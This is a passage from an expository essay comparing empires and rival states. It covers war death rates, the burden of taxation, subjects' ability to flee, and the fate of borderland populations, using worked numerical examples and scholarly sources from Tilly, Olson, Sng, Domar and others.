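Pinker's case also relies on comparing the share of people who die in war. One raid can kill a large part of a village, whereas few modern wars kill even 1 percent of a large country's population. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) argue in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* that much of this difference follows from population size, whatever the form of government.

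One example is a society of 300 people with 100 warriors, a third of its population. A country of 10 million with an army of 50,000 has only 0.5 percent of its people under arms. To match the small society's share, it would need an army of 3.3 million, which it would struggle to train, feed and pay. Its lower share therefore doesn't show that its people are more peaceful.

Across 295 societies, Oka and colleagues found that the size of the fighting force rises with population to the power of 0.86. A society with ten times as many people has about 7.2 times as many fighters, so the share who fight is 28 percent lower. But deaths rise with the number of fighters to the power of 1.18. When ten times as many people fight, about 15 times as many die, so each fighter is more likely to die.

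If we combine the two relationships, deaths would rise with population to the power of 0.86 × 1.18, or 1.01. A larger society would then lose almost the same share of its people in a war as a smaller one. This calculation is rough because the two results come from different datasets. Oka and colleagues compared population directly with deaths in the two world wars and found an exponent of 0.82, which suggests that larger countries lost a smaller share of their people.

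After accounting for population size, they found no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war, either in how many people fought or in how deadly the fighting was. But they had only 18 small societies for the first comparison and 21 for the second, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Their argument also matters less to a peasant than to a scholar of human nature. If living in a larger state halves a peasant's chance of dying in war, he is safer whether the cause is better government or population size alone. Kissel makes clear in *War, what is it good for?* that they are disputing the inference that falling percentages show civilisation has a pacifying effect.

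### Rare wars and doubtful death tolls

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study the statistics of extreme events, raised a different objection in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They analysed more than 500 wars from the past two thousand years and found that a few enormous ones account for a very large share of the deaths. With data like this, adding one more war to a sample of 1,000 can multiply the average death toll, whereas adding the tallest person in the world to a sample of 1,000 people hardly changes the average height.

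A record of a few decades will usually miss the largest wars, which makes the world look safer than it is. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the period since 1945 is too short to show that major war has become less likely, because wars on that scale were already typically more than a century apart. Their argument leaves open whether the risk has fallen, and it doesn't apply to Eisner's homicide figures, because one more murder barely changes the total.

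The older death tolls are another problem for Pinker. He took many of them from White, including the disputed one for the An Lushan rebellion. To compare old wars with modern ones, he also scaled the tolls up to the world's mid-twentieth-century population. That is reasonable for comparing risks, but it magnifies errors. If the world had a tenth of that population at the time of a war, overstating its deaths by 5 million adds 50 million to the scaled figure, about as many as died in the Second World War. But chroniclers probably left out many small wars, which would make the past look safer than it was.

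### How the period observed changes the ranking

The same difficulty affects any comparison between an empire that rarely collapses and rival states that often fight. Suppose nobody dies by violence during an empire's settled rule, but the empire collapses once every 300 years and the collapse kills 20 percent of the people. That averages 67 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Suppose also that two other regions are each divided among rival states. War kills 33 people per 100,000 every year in one, half the empire's average, and 133 in the other, twice the empire's average. For simplicity, assume each region's population stays about the same size.

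| Period a historian observes | Empire | Region with lighter war | Region with heavier war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years without a collapse | 0 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 years with a collapse | 200 | 33 | 133 |
| 300 years with one collapse | 67 | 33 | 133 |

*Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year*

Over the full 300 years, the empire is more dangerous than the region with lighter war and safer than the one with heavier war. But a historian who studied only a quiet century would rank the empire safest of the three, and one who studied only the century of the collapse would rank it most dangerous. The first mistake is more likely, because if the empire has a 1 in 300 chance of collapsing each year, 72 percent of centuries contain no collapse. Even a 300-year record has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

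The long-run average also describes hardly anyone's life. Most generations in the empire face no danger, while one loses a fifth of its people. In the regions with steady war, every generation bears some of the risk. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still choose different regions, particularly if one of them knew that the empire was young and stable.

A moderate error in the death toll would also change the ranking. If the collapse killed 10 percent of the people instead of 20, the empire would average 33 deaths per 100,000 a year, the same as the region with lighter war. If it killed 40 percent, the empire's average would match that of the region with heavier war. Plausible estimates of the death tolls from the An Lushan rebellion and the Mongol conquest of China each vary by more than a factor of two.

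## Who took more from subjects, rival states or empires?

Subjects had to support their ruler whether or not he kept them safe. They paid taxes, did forced labor (corvée) and served in his armies. Extraction includes all of these, as well as the bribes they paid to his officials and the rent they paid to landlords whose property he protected. As we saw, Europe's rival states collected far more tax per person than China did in the eighteenth century. But treasuries recorded only the money that reached them, and a peasant could lose much more than that.

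### Why war raises taxes

Charles Tilly, the sociologist who counted Europe's war years, argued that states wage wars and are in turn built by them. A king whose neighbour buys cannon has to buy cannon too, or he may lose his land. The income from his own estates won't cover the cost, so he taxes his subjects. He hires assessors, clerks and collectors to record who owns what and collect the tax. They keep their posts when the war ends, so the next tax is easier to raise. Where much of the wealth belongs to merchants who can hide it or take it abroad, the king may have to give an assembly some control over spending in return for the money.

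*Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) tests whether war raised state revenue, using data from twelve states between 1500 and 1800. War tended to raise revenue, but the amount depended on who held power. Town elites usually cooperated with a stronger central state, while rural lords resisted it. War therefore raised revenue most in commercial countries where townspeople were organised in representative assemblies, and in rural countries where authoritarian rulers faced unorganised lords. Poland-Lithuania was rural but had a powerful assembly of nobles, so its revenue stayed low.

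### Why a secure ruler takes less than a robber

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits in a 1993 article. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because he won't be back. A stationary bandit controls a district and expects to keep it, so he takes only part of the harvest and leaves people a reason to plant the next one.

Suppose a village would harvest 1,000 sacks of grain a year without taxes, and that each percentage point of tax makes the peasants grow 10 sacks fewer. At a tax of 20 percent, they harvest 800 sacks and the ruler gets 160. At 50 percent, they harvest 500 and he gets 250. At 80 percent, they harvest 200 and he gets 160 again. A ruler who wants as much grain as possible will choose 50 percent. The peasants then keep 250 sacks, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

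The ruler may also pay for improvements. If a dyke would raise the harvest from 500 sacks to 550, he would collect 25 more each year and the peasants would keep the other 25. He will build it if it costs him less than 25 sacks a year, though he and the peasants together would gain from it at any cost below 50.

He holds back only if he expects to stay. If he thinks an enemy will take the village before the next harvest, he does best to seize all 500 sacks now. By Olson's reasoning, rivalry could therefore make rulers greedier when they fear losing their land, while an emperor without rivals can be patient. But a patient emperor still takes the share that suits him, which in this example is half the harvest.

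### What reached the treasuries

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin 2018) compares central governments' yearly revenue per person. The last column shows this revenue in days of an unskilled worker's wages, because silver bought less in some countries than in others.

| State | Grams of silver, 1700–49 | Grams of silver, 1750–99 | Days' wages, 1750–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 7.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
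| Ottoman Empire | 15.5 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Spain | 41.6 | 63.1 | 10.0 |
| France | 46.6 | 66.4 | 11.4 |
| England | 93.5 | 158.4 | 12.6 |
| Dutch Republic | 161.1 | 170.7 | 22.8 |

In the second half of the century, England collected 38 times as much per person as China in silver, but only about ten times as much in days' wages. Ko and colleagues give a higher figure for China in 1750, 11.8 grams, so the levels are uncertain. Either way, China collected far less per person than western Europe, as their model of an emperor without rivals predicts.

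These governments had not always differed so much in how much they collected. In the early sixteenth century, most European states collected less than five days' wages per person. Karaman and Pamuk estimate in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (2010) that central taxes then came to less than 5 percent of output in most of Europe. By the 1780s they had risen to between 5 and 10 percent, and to more than 10 percent in Britain and the Netherlands. Ottoman cash revenue probably stayed below 4 percent throughout, or below 6 percent if we count the service of cavalrymen whom the sultan paid by letting them collect local dues. Ma and Rubin cite a rough estimate that China's official revenue was only 1 or 2 percent of output.

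No budget survives for the Roman Empire, but we can make a rough guess from the army, its largest expense. If each of the empire's 360,000 soldiers cost 1,000 sesterces a year, roughly an ordinary legionary's pay, that comes to 6 sesterces for each of the 60 million subjects. Milanovic's *Income Level and Income Inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean Region, c. 14–700* gives the usual estimate of average income in 14 CE as 380 sesterces. The army would then have taken less than 2 percent of income, and the whole state about 5 percent if all other spending was twice the soldiers' pay. This would put Rome near the Ottomans and well below eighteenth-century Britain.

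### Tax farmers and other middlemen

Early modern rulers seldom had enough reliable officials to collect taxes themselves, so many used tax farming, in which a private contractor pays the state in advance for the right to tax a district and keeps whatever he collects. Ottoman contracts at first typically ran for one year, which gave the contractor the same incentives as Olson's roving bandit. In the 1690s the government began to sell contracts for life, partly hoping the holders would take better care of the peasants. But the holders often divided their districts among subcontractors, and the state struggled to recover the contracts when the holders died.

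Middlemen kept a large share of what Ottoman subjects paid. Karaman and Pamuk report an estimate that the central treasury received 46 percent of the total burden in 1527–28 and 25 percent in 1661–62. For the eighteenth century, the historian Mehmet Genç puts the treasury's share at about a third, after the costs of collection. In France about 40 percent of the taxes collected reached the treasury, and in England about 90 percent did.

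Adjusting for these shares changes the ranking. If the 2 days' wages that the Ottoman treasury received per person were a third of what people paid, Ottoman subjects paid about 6 days' wages. The French paid more than 28 and the English 14. So the French may have paid twice as much as the English, although the English treasury received slightly more per person. The shares are estimates, and some of the money that didn't reach the treasury paid for local government. But they show that a treasury's revenue can grow without a heavier burden on taxpayers, if more of what they pay reaches it. Karaman and Pamuk attribute a significant part of Europe's increase to this kind of centralisation.

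### Why did the Qing emperors ask for so little?

An emperor following Olson's logic would have taken much more than 1 or 2 percent. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011), the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng argues that the Qing emperors couldn't, because their empire was too large to supervise. In his account, officials far from the capital could steal more because the emperor was less likely to find out, so the emperor had to take less himself to keep overtaxed peasants from rebelling.

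Suppose peasants who harvest 100 sacks will rebel if they lose more than 20. Near the capital, officials dare to steal only 5, so the emperor can take 15. In a distant province they steal 15, so he can take only 5. The official tax is three times as high near the capital, but the peasants lose 20 sacks in both places.

As this predicts, Sng finds that land taxes per person were higher near Beijing, even after allowing for other regional differences. Officials had several ways to take more than the law allowed. A county magistrate could add a tiny amount to every household's bill, demand payment in copper coins at a bad exchange rate, or have his clerks reject good silver as impure. He avoided doing this to the gentry, who held official degrees and had the connections to complain, so commoners bore most of the cost.

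In the early nineteenth century an average magistrate made about 30,000 taels of silver a year this way, on top of a salary and official supplement of at most about 2,300. Since 6.8 taels fed and clothed a person for a year, his extra income could have supported more than 4,000 people. The empire's 1,500 magistrates together took about 45 million taels, more than the 40 million or so in tax silver that reached the state. (Some of this money paid for staff and other costs of local government.)

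Adding the magistrates' income roughly doubles the official tax, but the total is still low by European standards. However, Sng also cites a much higher estimate, that the illegal income of all officials equaled 22 percent of China's agricultural output in 1873. If farming made up two thirds of the economy, that would be about 15 percent of total output, close to the 18 percent that the British government collected in 1810. These estimates are too far apart for us to say with confidence that Chinese peasants paid less overall than British ones.

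Ma and Rubin explain the low official taxes differently. They argue that the emperor was too powerful to make a believable promise to his tax collectors. If he paid them good salaries, he could confiscate their savings the next time he ran short, and no court would stop him. They therefore preferred income he couldn't see. He let them add their own illegal charges and kept the official tax low enough to leave room for these. In their model, the emperor may even choose not to monitor his collectors when monitoring costs nothing, because they would quit if he knew what they earned.

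A reform in the 1720s suggests how this could work. The Yongzheng emperor legalised some of the local surcharges and used them to give officials a supplement called "honesty-nourishing silver". It succeeded for a few years, but once the money was on the books, higher officials could take it when they ran short, and magistrates went back to illegal charges. Some even resisted having their salaries raised. Ma and Rubin acknowledge that the next emperor had other reasons to abandon the reform, including a reluctance to raise the official tax.

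Their theory fits Europe less well. They class France and Spain as absolutist, like China, and England and the Dutch Republic as constrained by law. Yet in the late eighteenth century France collected taxes worth 11.4 days' wages per person, only about a day less than England. Either French kings were more constrained than the label suggests, or unchecked power was not enough to keep taxes low.

### Labour, soldiers and rent

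Much of what peasants gave up was labour, which did not appear in accounts of money. The early Han required a month of labour a year from each adult man. For a household of five with one adult man, that came to 6 days' work per person, more than four times what the Qing treasury collected per person in the late eighteenth century, measured in days' work. An empire that relied on corvée could therefore have had low money taxes and still taken a great deal.

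Military service is harder to compare because the state fed and usually paid its soldiers. Soldiers gave up whatever they could have earned at home beyond their pay, and they risked dying. Rival states usually took a larger share of their people into their armies, as the earlier figures for Prussia and Qing China showed.

Rent could cancel out the benefit of a low tax. Suppose a tenant harvests 100 sacks and will leave the farm if he keeps fewer than 50. If the state takes 10, the landlord can charge 40. If the state abolishes the tax, the landlord can raise the rent to 50, and the tenant is no better off. This happens only where land is scarce enough that landlords can easily find another tenant, but a growing population under a long peace tends to make land that scarce.

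In the Ottoman Empire, rent and tax were hard to tell apart. The sultan claimed to own most farmland, and in the sixteenth century his cavalrymen fought in return for the right to collect rent, taxes and labour dues from the peasants. Together, these were worth far more than the cash the central treasury received.

### How close did elites come to taking everything?

Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson developed a measure that doesn't depend on who took the income. They start from the fact that a ruling class can't take the food people need to survive, at least not for long. If average income is twice subsistence, a tiny elite can take at most half of all income, because everyone else needs the other half to survive. If it is only 1.25 times subsistence, the elite can take at most a fifth.

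Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has all of it. Where a tiny elite takes the whole surplus, the Gini equals the elite's share of income, so its maximum is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The three economists divide a society's actual Gini by this maximum to get its extraction ratio. The average ratio across 28 premodern societies was above three quarters. Elites in these societies typically came much closer to the maximum than elites in rich countries do today, because modern incomes are so far above subsistence.

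The ratio depends heavily on the estimate of average income. For the Roman Empire in 14 CE, Milanovic reports estimates of 2.11 and 1.42 times subsistence, which put the maximum Gini at 0.53 and 0.30. An actual Gini of 0.25 would have been 48 percent of the maximum on the first estimate and 84 percent on the second. The ratio also counts a merchant's profit the same way as a landlord's rent or an official's bribe, although the merchant may have earned it without forcing anyone.

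It does help explain why inequality could fall when an empire collapsed. Milanovic thinks incomes around the Mediterranean were probably more equal in 700 than under Augustus, the first Roman emperor. But average income had dropped to only about 15 percent above subsistence, so the Gini could not have been higher than about 0.13. The elites of 700 may have been as greedy as Roman elites but had less to take.

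### What did subjects get back?

The Qing spent about half of their revenue on soldiers and another 17 percent on officials' salaries. A little over 10 percent went to public goods such as river works and famine relief, according to Ma and Rubin. That was only about an eighth of a day's wage per person each year, but across the empire it came to more than 120 tons of silver, about a third of the Dutch Republic's entire revenue. An empire could pay for dykes on a great river, or move grain from a province with a good harvest to one with a famine, at a small cost to each taxpayer.

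These services had weaknesses too. Sng cites research showing that provinces often let their own granaries run down once they received relief from the centre. He also finds that the state was already cutting public services in the second half of the eighteenth century, before the rebellions that historians often blame. The imperial roads and relay stations carried troops and official messages, so the peasants who benefited were mainly those who lived nearby.

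European states before 1800 spent their taxes mainly on war. In exchange, people in some of them had better protection for their property. An English shopkeeper could go to a court that the king did not fully control. In China, the same magistrate collected taxes and judged lawsuits, and by 1850 he served nearly 300,000 people. But courts that protected property also protected landlords, and farm labourers owned little property.

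A state trusted to repay its debts could borrow for a war and spread the cost over many years. The Ottoman government paid interest of 12 to 15 percent or more, and in emergencies it put less silver in its coins. Between 1808 and 1839 its main coin lost more than 80 percent of its silver and prices rose more than fivefold, which hurt anyone with savings or a fixed wage. British taxpayers avoided that, but they had to pay the interest on their government's debt. By the end of the eighteenth century nearly 70 percent of British revenue came from customs and excise duties, which raised the price of goods that ordinary people bought.

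England and the Dutch Republic had the strongest assemblies in the table and also the highest taxes. Their assemblies made taxing easier because the wealthy men who sat in them were more willing to approve taxes when they could control how the government spent the money. These taxes included an excise on beer, and most of the people who paid it had no vote.

### Rivalry or administrative reach?

Rivalry explains why European governments wanted so much money, but whether they could get it depended on how well they could find, count and supervise taxpayers and officials. The Ottomans fought European rivals for centuries, yet their revenue was hardly higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s. Between 1700 and 1780 their army shrank slightly while Austria's quadrupled and Russia's grew almost eightfold. After a series of defeats they took power back from provincial middlemen, and by the First World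 War central revenue had increased more than fifteenfold. This fits Tilly's theory, though the pressure of war took a very long time to produce this change.

Japan is the best evidence that a state could tax heavily without a rival. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled it as a stable dictatorship from the early seventeenth century and kept the peace for more than two hundred years. In 2014, Sng and Moriguchi found that Japan collected more tax per person than Qing China and provided more local public goods. Since neither country had an equal rival, Japan's smaller size is a better explanation for the difference than rivalry. But Japanese lords kept their own lands and retainers, so the shogun was not in the same position as a Chinese emperor.

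Unity alone can't explain how little the Qing collected. *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China* describes the Qing state as probably the smallest of any dynasty since Qin, relative to its economy. Earlier emperors also governed a unified China with similar roads and messengers, but they took more.

Still, unification tended to weaken a government's reach. In the sixth century, three rival states in China had about 2,300 counties between them. Less than fifty years later, the Sui had reunited the country and governed it with only 1,255. In 1750 the Qing had one civilian official for every 11,250 people, whereas England two centuries earlier had one royal official for every 4,000. Peasants in a large empire often paid the ruler less tax because he had fewer officials to collect it, but he also had fewer to stop a magistrate from robbing them.

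Subjects may have fared worst under a state with long reach and no rival. Qin was such a state after 221 BCE, when it still had the registers it had built for its wars.

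## Did rivalry give rulers a reason to treat subjects better?

A few decades before Qin unified China, one of its advisers urged the king to win farmers away from neighbouring states by offering them an easier life. His plan relied on an exit option, a subject's ability to escape a ruler by moving to another state or beyond the reach of any state. Defenders of rivalry argue that rulers had to treat subjects better when those subjects could leave.

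### Qin's plan to lure its neighbours' farmers

The plan appears in "Attracting the People", a chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, the collection associated with the reformer Shang Yang. Tong (2016), in *On the composition of the "Attracting the people" chapter*, dates it to 78 years after Shang Yang's death, just after the battle of Changping, and thinks a follower wrote it. Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, says the book as a whole treats the contest between states as zero-sum. To win it, a king needed full granaries as well as a large army, but a farmer on campaign could not tend his fields.

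*Encouragement of Immigration*, in J. J. L. Duyvendak's translation on the Chinese Text Project, sets out the adviser's solution. Fields should cover six tenths of a country, he wrote, but in Qin grain grew on less than two tenths. (The English version has two fifths, but the Chinese text beside it has two tenths.) The neighbouring states of Han, Wei and Zhao had too many people and too little land. He wanted Qin to offer their people fields and houses, and exempt them from taxes and military service for three generations. The newcomers would grow food while Qin's existing population fought. The neighbours would also lose every farmer who moved, so he thought immigration could weaken them more than three great victories had, including Changping.

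His figures can't come from a survey. By his ratio of workers to land, Qin alone could have fed 25 million farm workers, while the whole empire may later have had only about 20 million people. But he also admitted, awkwardly for his king, that people from neighbouring states weren't moving to Qin, even though it had spare land, because life in Qin was too hard.

Other officials objected that hardship made Qin strong and that generous exemptions had made its neighbours weak. The adviser proposed exempting people in Qin's hills and marshes from military service for ten years, but the rest of the old population would still have to fight. He also proposed that Qin's armies stop states that refused to submit from sowing in spring, eat their food in summer and seize their harvest in autumn. The migrants would therefore have been growing grain for an army that was starving their former neighbours.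 Rivalry gave Qin more reason to be generous to people it did not yet control than to most of its existing subjects.

We don't know whether the king accepted the plan. In the final wars of unification, Qin conscripted men from newly conquered land as well as from its old territory, and one of its commanders had the title General of New Subjects. The new subjects had been conquered rather than invited, but their conscription suggests that Qin might not have kept a promise of three generations without military service once the next big war began.

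### Mencius and the humane king

The philosopher Mencius had given kings similar advice for moral reasons. Around 320 BCE, King Hui of Wei complained to Mencius that although he moved grain to districts with famine, his population didn't grow and his neighbours' didn't shrink. Mencius told him to lower taxes, lighten punishments and leave farmers alone in the busy seasons. He later told the king's successor that people would flow to a ruler who took no pleasure in killing, as water flows downwards.

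The *Book of Lord Shang* uses the same image with a different meaning: "The people follow after benefit as water flows downward." In this view a king didn't have to be humane, because he could attract people with land and tax relief. The chapter "Attracting the People" includes the remark that "it is difficult to await a sage". Both writers took for granted that kings wanted more subjects. But they were trying to persuade kings, and neither text shows that many farmers moved or that any king became gentler to attract them.

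Qin also tried to keep its people from leaving. Lander quotes a passage in the *Book of Lord Shang* that recommends recording births and deaths so that people will not run away from growing grain. Another passage recommends putting mountains and wetlands under state control, so that people who hated farming would have no other way to eat. A legal text from the Shuihudi tomb implies that officials tattooed subjects who fled the state and sentenced them to hard labour. In Sima Qian's biography of Shang Yang, Shang Yang himself is refused a room at an inn while on the run, because his own laws forbade lodging a guest without papers. The story may well be a legend, since Pines warns that the biography contains many literary embellishments.

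The rewards Qin did offer its people also caused harm. A soldier who earned a rank could receive slaves to help him farm, and those slaves might be captured commoners.

### Could lenient rulers outgrow harsh ones?

Rivalry might favour lenient rulers even if nobody can move. Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, model states that compete for a fixed amount of land. Their subjects are both farmers and soldiers, so a state with more people can take more land. If state A has N(A) people and military power m(A), and state B has N(B) and m(B), then A's share of the land is

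m(A) × N(A)^d ÷ [m(A) × N(A)^d + m(B) × N(B)^d]

The exponent d is called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a state with twice as many people as its rival holds twice as much land if their military power is equal. At 0, population makes no difference. Mountains between states could lower decisiveness, and Chu and colleagues use this to explain why Europe stayed divided while China tended towards unity.

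Suppose two states start with equal populations, soil and military power, and decisiveness is 1. One ruler takes 20 percent of the harvest and the other takes 40. Land per person is then always the same in both states, so a farmer would grow the same 100 sacks in either, but keep 80 under the first ruler and 60 under the second. In the model, the number of children people raise is proportional to what they keep. The ratio of the low-tax population to the high-tax population is therefore multiplied by 80/60, or about 1.33, each generation. After ten generations the low-tax population is about 18 times as large as the other and holds 95 percent of the land.

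When decisiveness is below 1, the harsh ruler's state survives, so a ruler protected by high mountains can keep taxes high forever. If the harvest from a fixed area rises with the square root of the population, as in the imaginary valley at the start, the low-tax state ends up with 3.2 times as many people at a decisiveness of 0.5, and 1.8 times as many at 0.

In this model, rivalry doesn't give rulers a reason to lower taxes. Each ruler weighs his own consumption against his wish for a large future population, and he would choose the same tax rate without rivals. Competition only shifts land from harsh rulers to lenient ones. At 25 years per generation, this shift takes 250 years in the example, and a farmer who lives and dies under the 40 percent tax gets nothing from it.

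Chu and colleagues also assume that rulers consume all the tax revenue themselves, so a higher tax never buys a better army. European kings spent much of their revenue on war, which makes this a serious omission. With the same square-root harvest, the high-tax state would win the contest if its military power were more than 1.78 times its rival's. It collects twice as much per person, so it would win if military power rose in proportion to revenue per person.

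Chu and colleagues present Qin's victory as support for their model, because Qin had good irrigation, strong soldiers and reforms that limited what aristocrats could extract. But peasants still owed grain and labour to the state, so Qin's military power may have mattered more than any leniency.

### Why restraint brought more people, not richer ones

Even a lenient ruler's victory doesn't make his subjects permanently better off. As in the imaginary valley, a lighter tax eventually leaves more people on the land, each keeping as much as before. If each person must keep 10 sacks for the population to hold steady, each must grow 12.5 sacks under a 20 percent tax and 16.7 under a 40 percent tax, so the same area supports 78 percent more people under the lower tax.

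Subjects of the lenient ruler do live better while the contest lasts. If the two states are equal in size and the region's total population is steady, his subjects keep 11.4 sacks each and his rival's keep 8.6. The lenient ruler's subjects have more children than needed to replace themselves, and those children farm land that the other state is losing. Once they have filled almost the whole region, their income falls back towards 10 sacks. The competition never helps the harsh ruler's subjects, because their families shrink until his state has almost disappeared.

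Rivalry can help people sooner if they can move. In a 2008 model by the economist Cem Karayalcin, rulers compete over taxes because their subjects can leave. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks a year and keeps 60 under a 40 percent tax, while a neighbouring king would let him keep 80. If moving would cost him the equivalent of 15 sacks a year, he would be better off leaving unless his ruler cut the tax to 35 percent. The threat of leaving is enough, so nobody may have to move. But if moving would cost 25 sacks a year, the ruler can keep the tax at 40 percent. In a Malthusian economy, lower taxes would still lead to larger families, which would eventually use up the gain, but the farmer and perhaps his children would benefit first.

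### Who could really leave?

The Huguenots, French Protestants, are the best-known example of people leaving one European ruler for another. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed their religion and forbade ordinary believers to emigrate. Men caught at the border could be sent to row in the galleys, but perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 people got away. Within weeks of the ban, Frederick William of Brandenburg offered them empty houses, building materials and years of tax relief. His lands had lost many people in the Thirty Years' War, so he was in much the same position as Qin and made much the same offer.

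Many Huguenots were skilled weavers, merchants and craftsmen who could take their knowledge with them. Scheidel credits this freedom to move with protecting innovators, and the refugees did gain from having somewhere to go. But most French Protestants stayed and had to convert, at least outwardly. The loss of the refugees did not persuade Louis to restore Protestants' rights. Those who stayed waited a century for legal status, which the French crown granted only in 1787.

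Frederick William was less generous to Brandenburg's own peasants. In 1653 he had confirmed his nobles' power over the people on their estates in return for money to pay for an army. Rivalry therefore gave him reason both to welcome foreign weavers and to leave local serfs under their lords' control.

Some serfs could escape without leaving the country. In much of medieval Germany, a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day without his lord reclaiming him became free, which gave rise to the saying that town air makes you free. Towns wanted workers and had their own walls and courts, so the competition was more within kingdoms than between them. Only a minority could escape this way, because towns were small and unhealthy and a newcomer needed a way to earn his living. Lords also resisted, and in 1232 Emperor Frederick II confirmed a privilege that forbade towns to take in the princes'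 dependents.

People could also flee beyond the reach of any state. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia and south-west China descend from lowlanders who fled taxes, corvée, conscription and slavery. They moved their fields often and grew root crops that could stay in the ground, where tax collectors could hardly find or seize them. Lowland kings, who were short of people, raided for captives and in some places tattooed their subjects to show whom they served.

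Critics reply that people also lived in the hills for trade or because their ancestors had, and that written evidence of mass flight is thin. Hill chiefs could be slavers too. If Scott is broadly right, though, this kind of escape depended more on terrain than on rivalry. A peasant could flee to the mountains from an emperor as well as from a petty king, if any were nearby. The proposal to put Qin's mountains and wetlands under state control would have made such escapes harder.

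A single ruler could try to close off escape across a vast area, as late Roman emperors did when they tied many tenant farmers, known as *coloni*, to the land where officials had registered them for tax. In 332 Constantine ordered that anyone who sheltered another landowner's *colonus* had to return him and pay the tax he owed for the time he was away. *Coloni* who planned to run could be put in chains. Emperors kept issuing such laws, which suggests that people kept running and landowners kept hiding them. Landlords competed for workers even without rival states, and the government was trying to stop that competition.

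### When scarce workers lost their freedom

A ruler who fears losing workers can treat them better, but he can also forbid them to leave, as Constantine did. This is a serious problem with the case for exit. In a 1970 article on the causes of slavery and serfdom, Domar explained such bans by arguing that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off others' work can't all exist together.

Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that nobody owns. He won't pay a landlord 40 sacks for a similar field, so a landlord with free tenants earns almost nothing. If the state stops peasants from leaving, the landlord can take the 40 sacks. With a hundred peasants, he gains 4,000 sacks a year, which gives him a reason to pay for guards and support a government that returns runaways. Landlords gain more from binding workers when workers are scarce relative to land.

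Domar's main example was Russia. As it expanded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, peasants could leave for new land in the south and east. But the tsars needed cavalrymen for wars against Poland, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and paid them largely with estates, which were worthless without peasants. The government gradually restricted peasants' right to move, and the law code of 1649 removed the time limit for recovering runaways. Rivalry made the tsars need more from their subjects and helped turn peasants into serfs.

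Domar knew that western Europe didn't fit a simple rule that scarce labour brings bondage. After the Black Death, English landlords tried to hold down wages and stop workers from moving, but serfdom faded over the next two centuries. To bind workers, landlords had to be able to act together, with a state willing and able to enforce their claims. Where landlords quietly hired their neighbours' runaways, workers could still bargain.

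Rival kings, like rival landlords, were tempted to attract each other's peasants by demanding less from them. Suppose two kings each have 1,000 peasants and take 40 sacks from every peasant, so each king collects 40,000. If one lowers his demand to 30 and attracts 500 of the other's peasants, he collects 45,000 and his rival only 20,000. The rival will then match the lower rate, and if the peasants divide equally again, both kings collect 30,000. This competition benefits the peasants but leaves both kings with less, so the kings have a reason to agree to return peasants who flee.

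A rival state offers people no escape if its ruler sends them back, and some rival rulers agreed to do this. Around 1259 BCE, after decades of hostility between their states, Ramesses II of Egypt and the Hittite king Hattusili III signed a treaty that required each to return people who fled to the other. It also protected those sent back from mutilation or death. In the 430s CE the eastern Romans promised the Huns that they would hand over fugitives. Treaties like these were hard to enforce on remote borders, and some covered nobles or deserters more than farmers.

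### When did leaving help?

The Huguenot weavers had several advantages that most peasants lacked. They carried their skills with them, while a farmer depended on the field he had cleared, his animals and the neighbours who would help him through a bad harvest. Another ruler wanted the weavers and had no agreement with Louis to send them back. And the French border was too long for Louis's guards to watch all of it.

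The option to leave helped those who stayed only if their ruler also believed that he would lose more by demanding more from them than by easing their burdens, and that guards, registers or treaties would not be a cheaper way to keep them. This was most likely where people were valuable, moving was easy and borders were poorly controlled. But a ruler who valued his workers highly could have just as much reason to strengthen the border.

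Those who did leave depended on the new ruler to keep his word. A family deciding whether to go to Qin could ask for land and three generations of exemption. But once it had given up its old farm and Qin had registered it, the family would have had to escape again if the king changed his mind.

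## What happened to people who lived between rival powers?

People near a border could escape their ruler more easily than most, but they also lived where rival armies met. Averages for a whole state hide what happened to them. *Slave Hunting and Slave Redemption as a Business Enterprise* (Kołodziejczyk 2006) reports an estimate that Tatar raiders carried off about 200,000 people from Poland-Lithuania between 1605 and 1633. If the country had 10 million inhabitants, it lost 2 percent. But the raiders came from the steppe to the south. If all the captives lived in a border region of one million people (a round number for illustration), that region lost 20 percent.

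### Armenia, 1604: emptying the land

The Ottoman Empire and Safavid Persia divided Armenia between them and fought over it for more than a century. Since armies lived off the land, a general who couldn't hold a province could still make it useless to his enemy by burning it. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Julfa i. Safavid Period*, both sides often did this.

In 1603 the Persian ruler, Shah Abbas I, marched against the Ottomans and stopped for three days at Julfa, an Armenian town of about 10,000 people that had grown rich from the silk trade. In *Book of History* (2010), a translated seventeenth-century Armenian chronicle, Arak'el of Tabriz writes that the townspeople laid carpets from the river to a merchant's house and gave the shah a tray of gold coins. Abbas then besieged Erevan. His troops rounded up men from the surrounding province and drove the Christians among them ahead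 of the cavalry, trapping them between the two armies. Arak'el hated the shah, whom he calls a snake from the underworld, so he may have exaggerated.

Rich and important people also suffered from the change of rulers. Srapion was one of three rival heads of the Armenian Church. Ottoman creditors had seized him over debts that the other two had run up, and he paid to get away. Abbas then declared that his treasury now owned everything the Ottomans had owned in the province, including those loans. He made the other two churchmen pay in full. The men sent to fetch Srapion beat him in a public square until he borrowed a large sum to buy his release.

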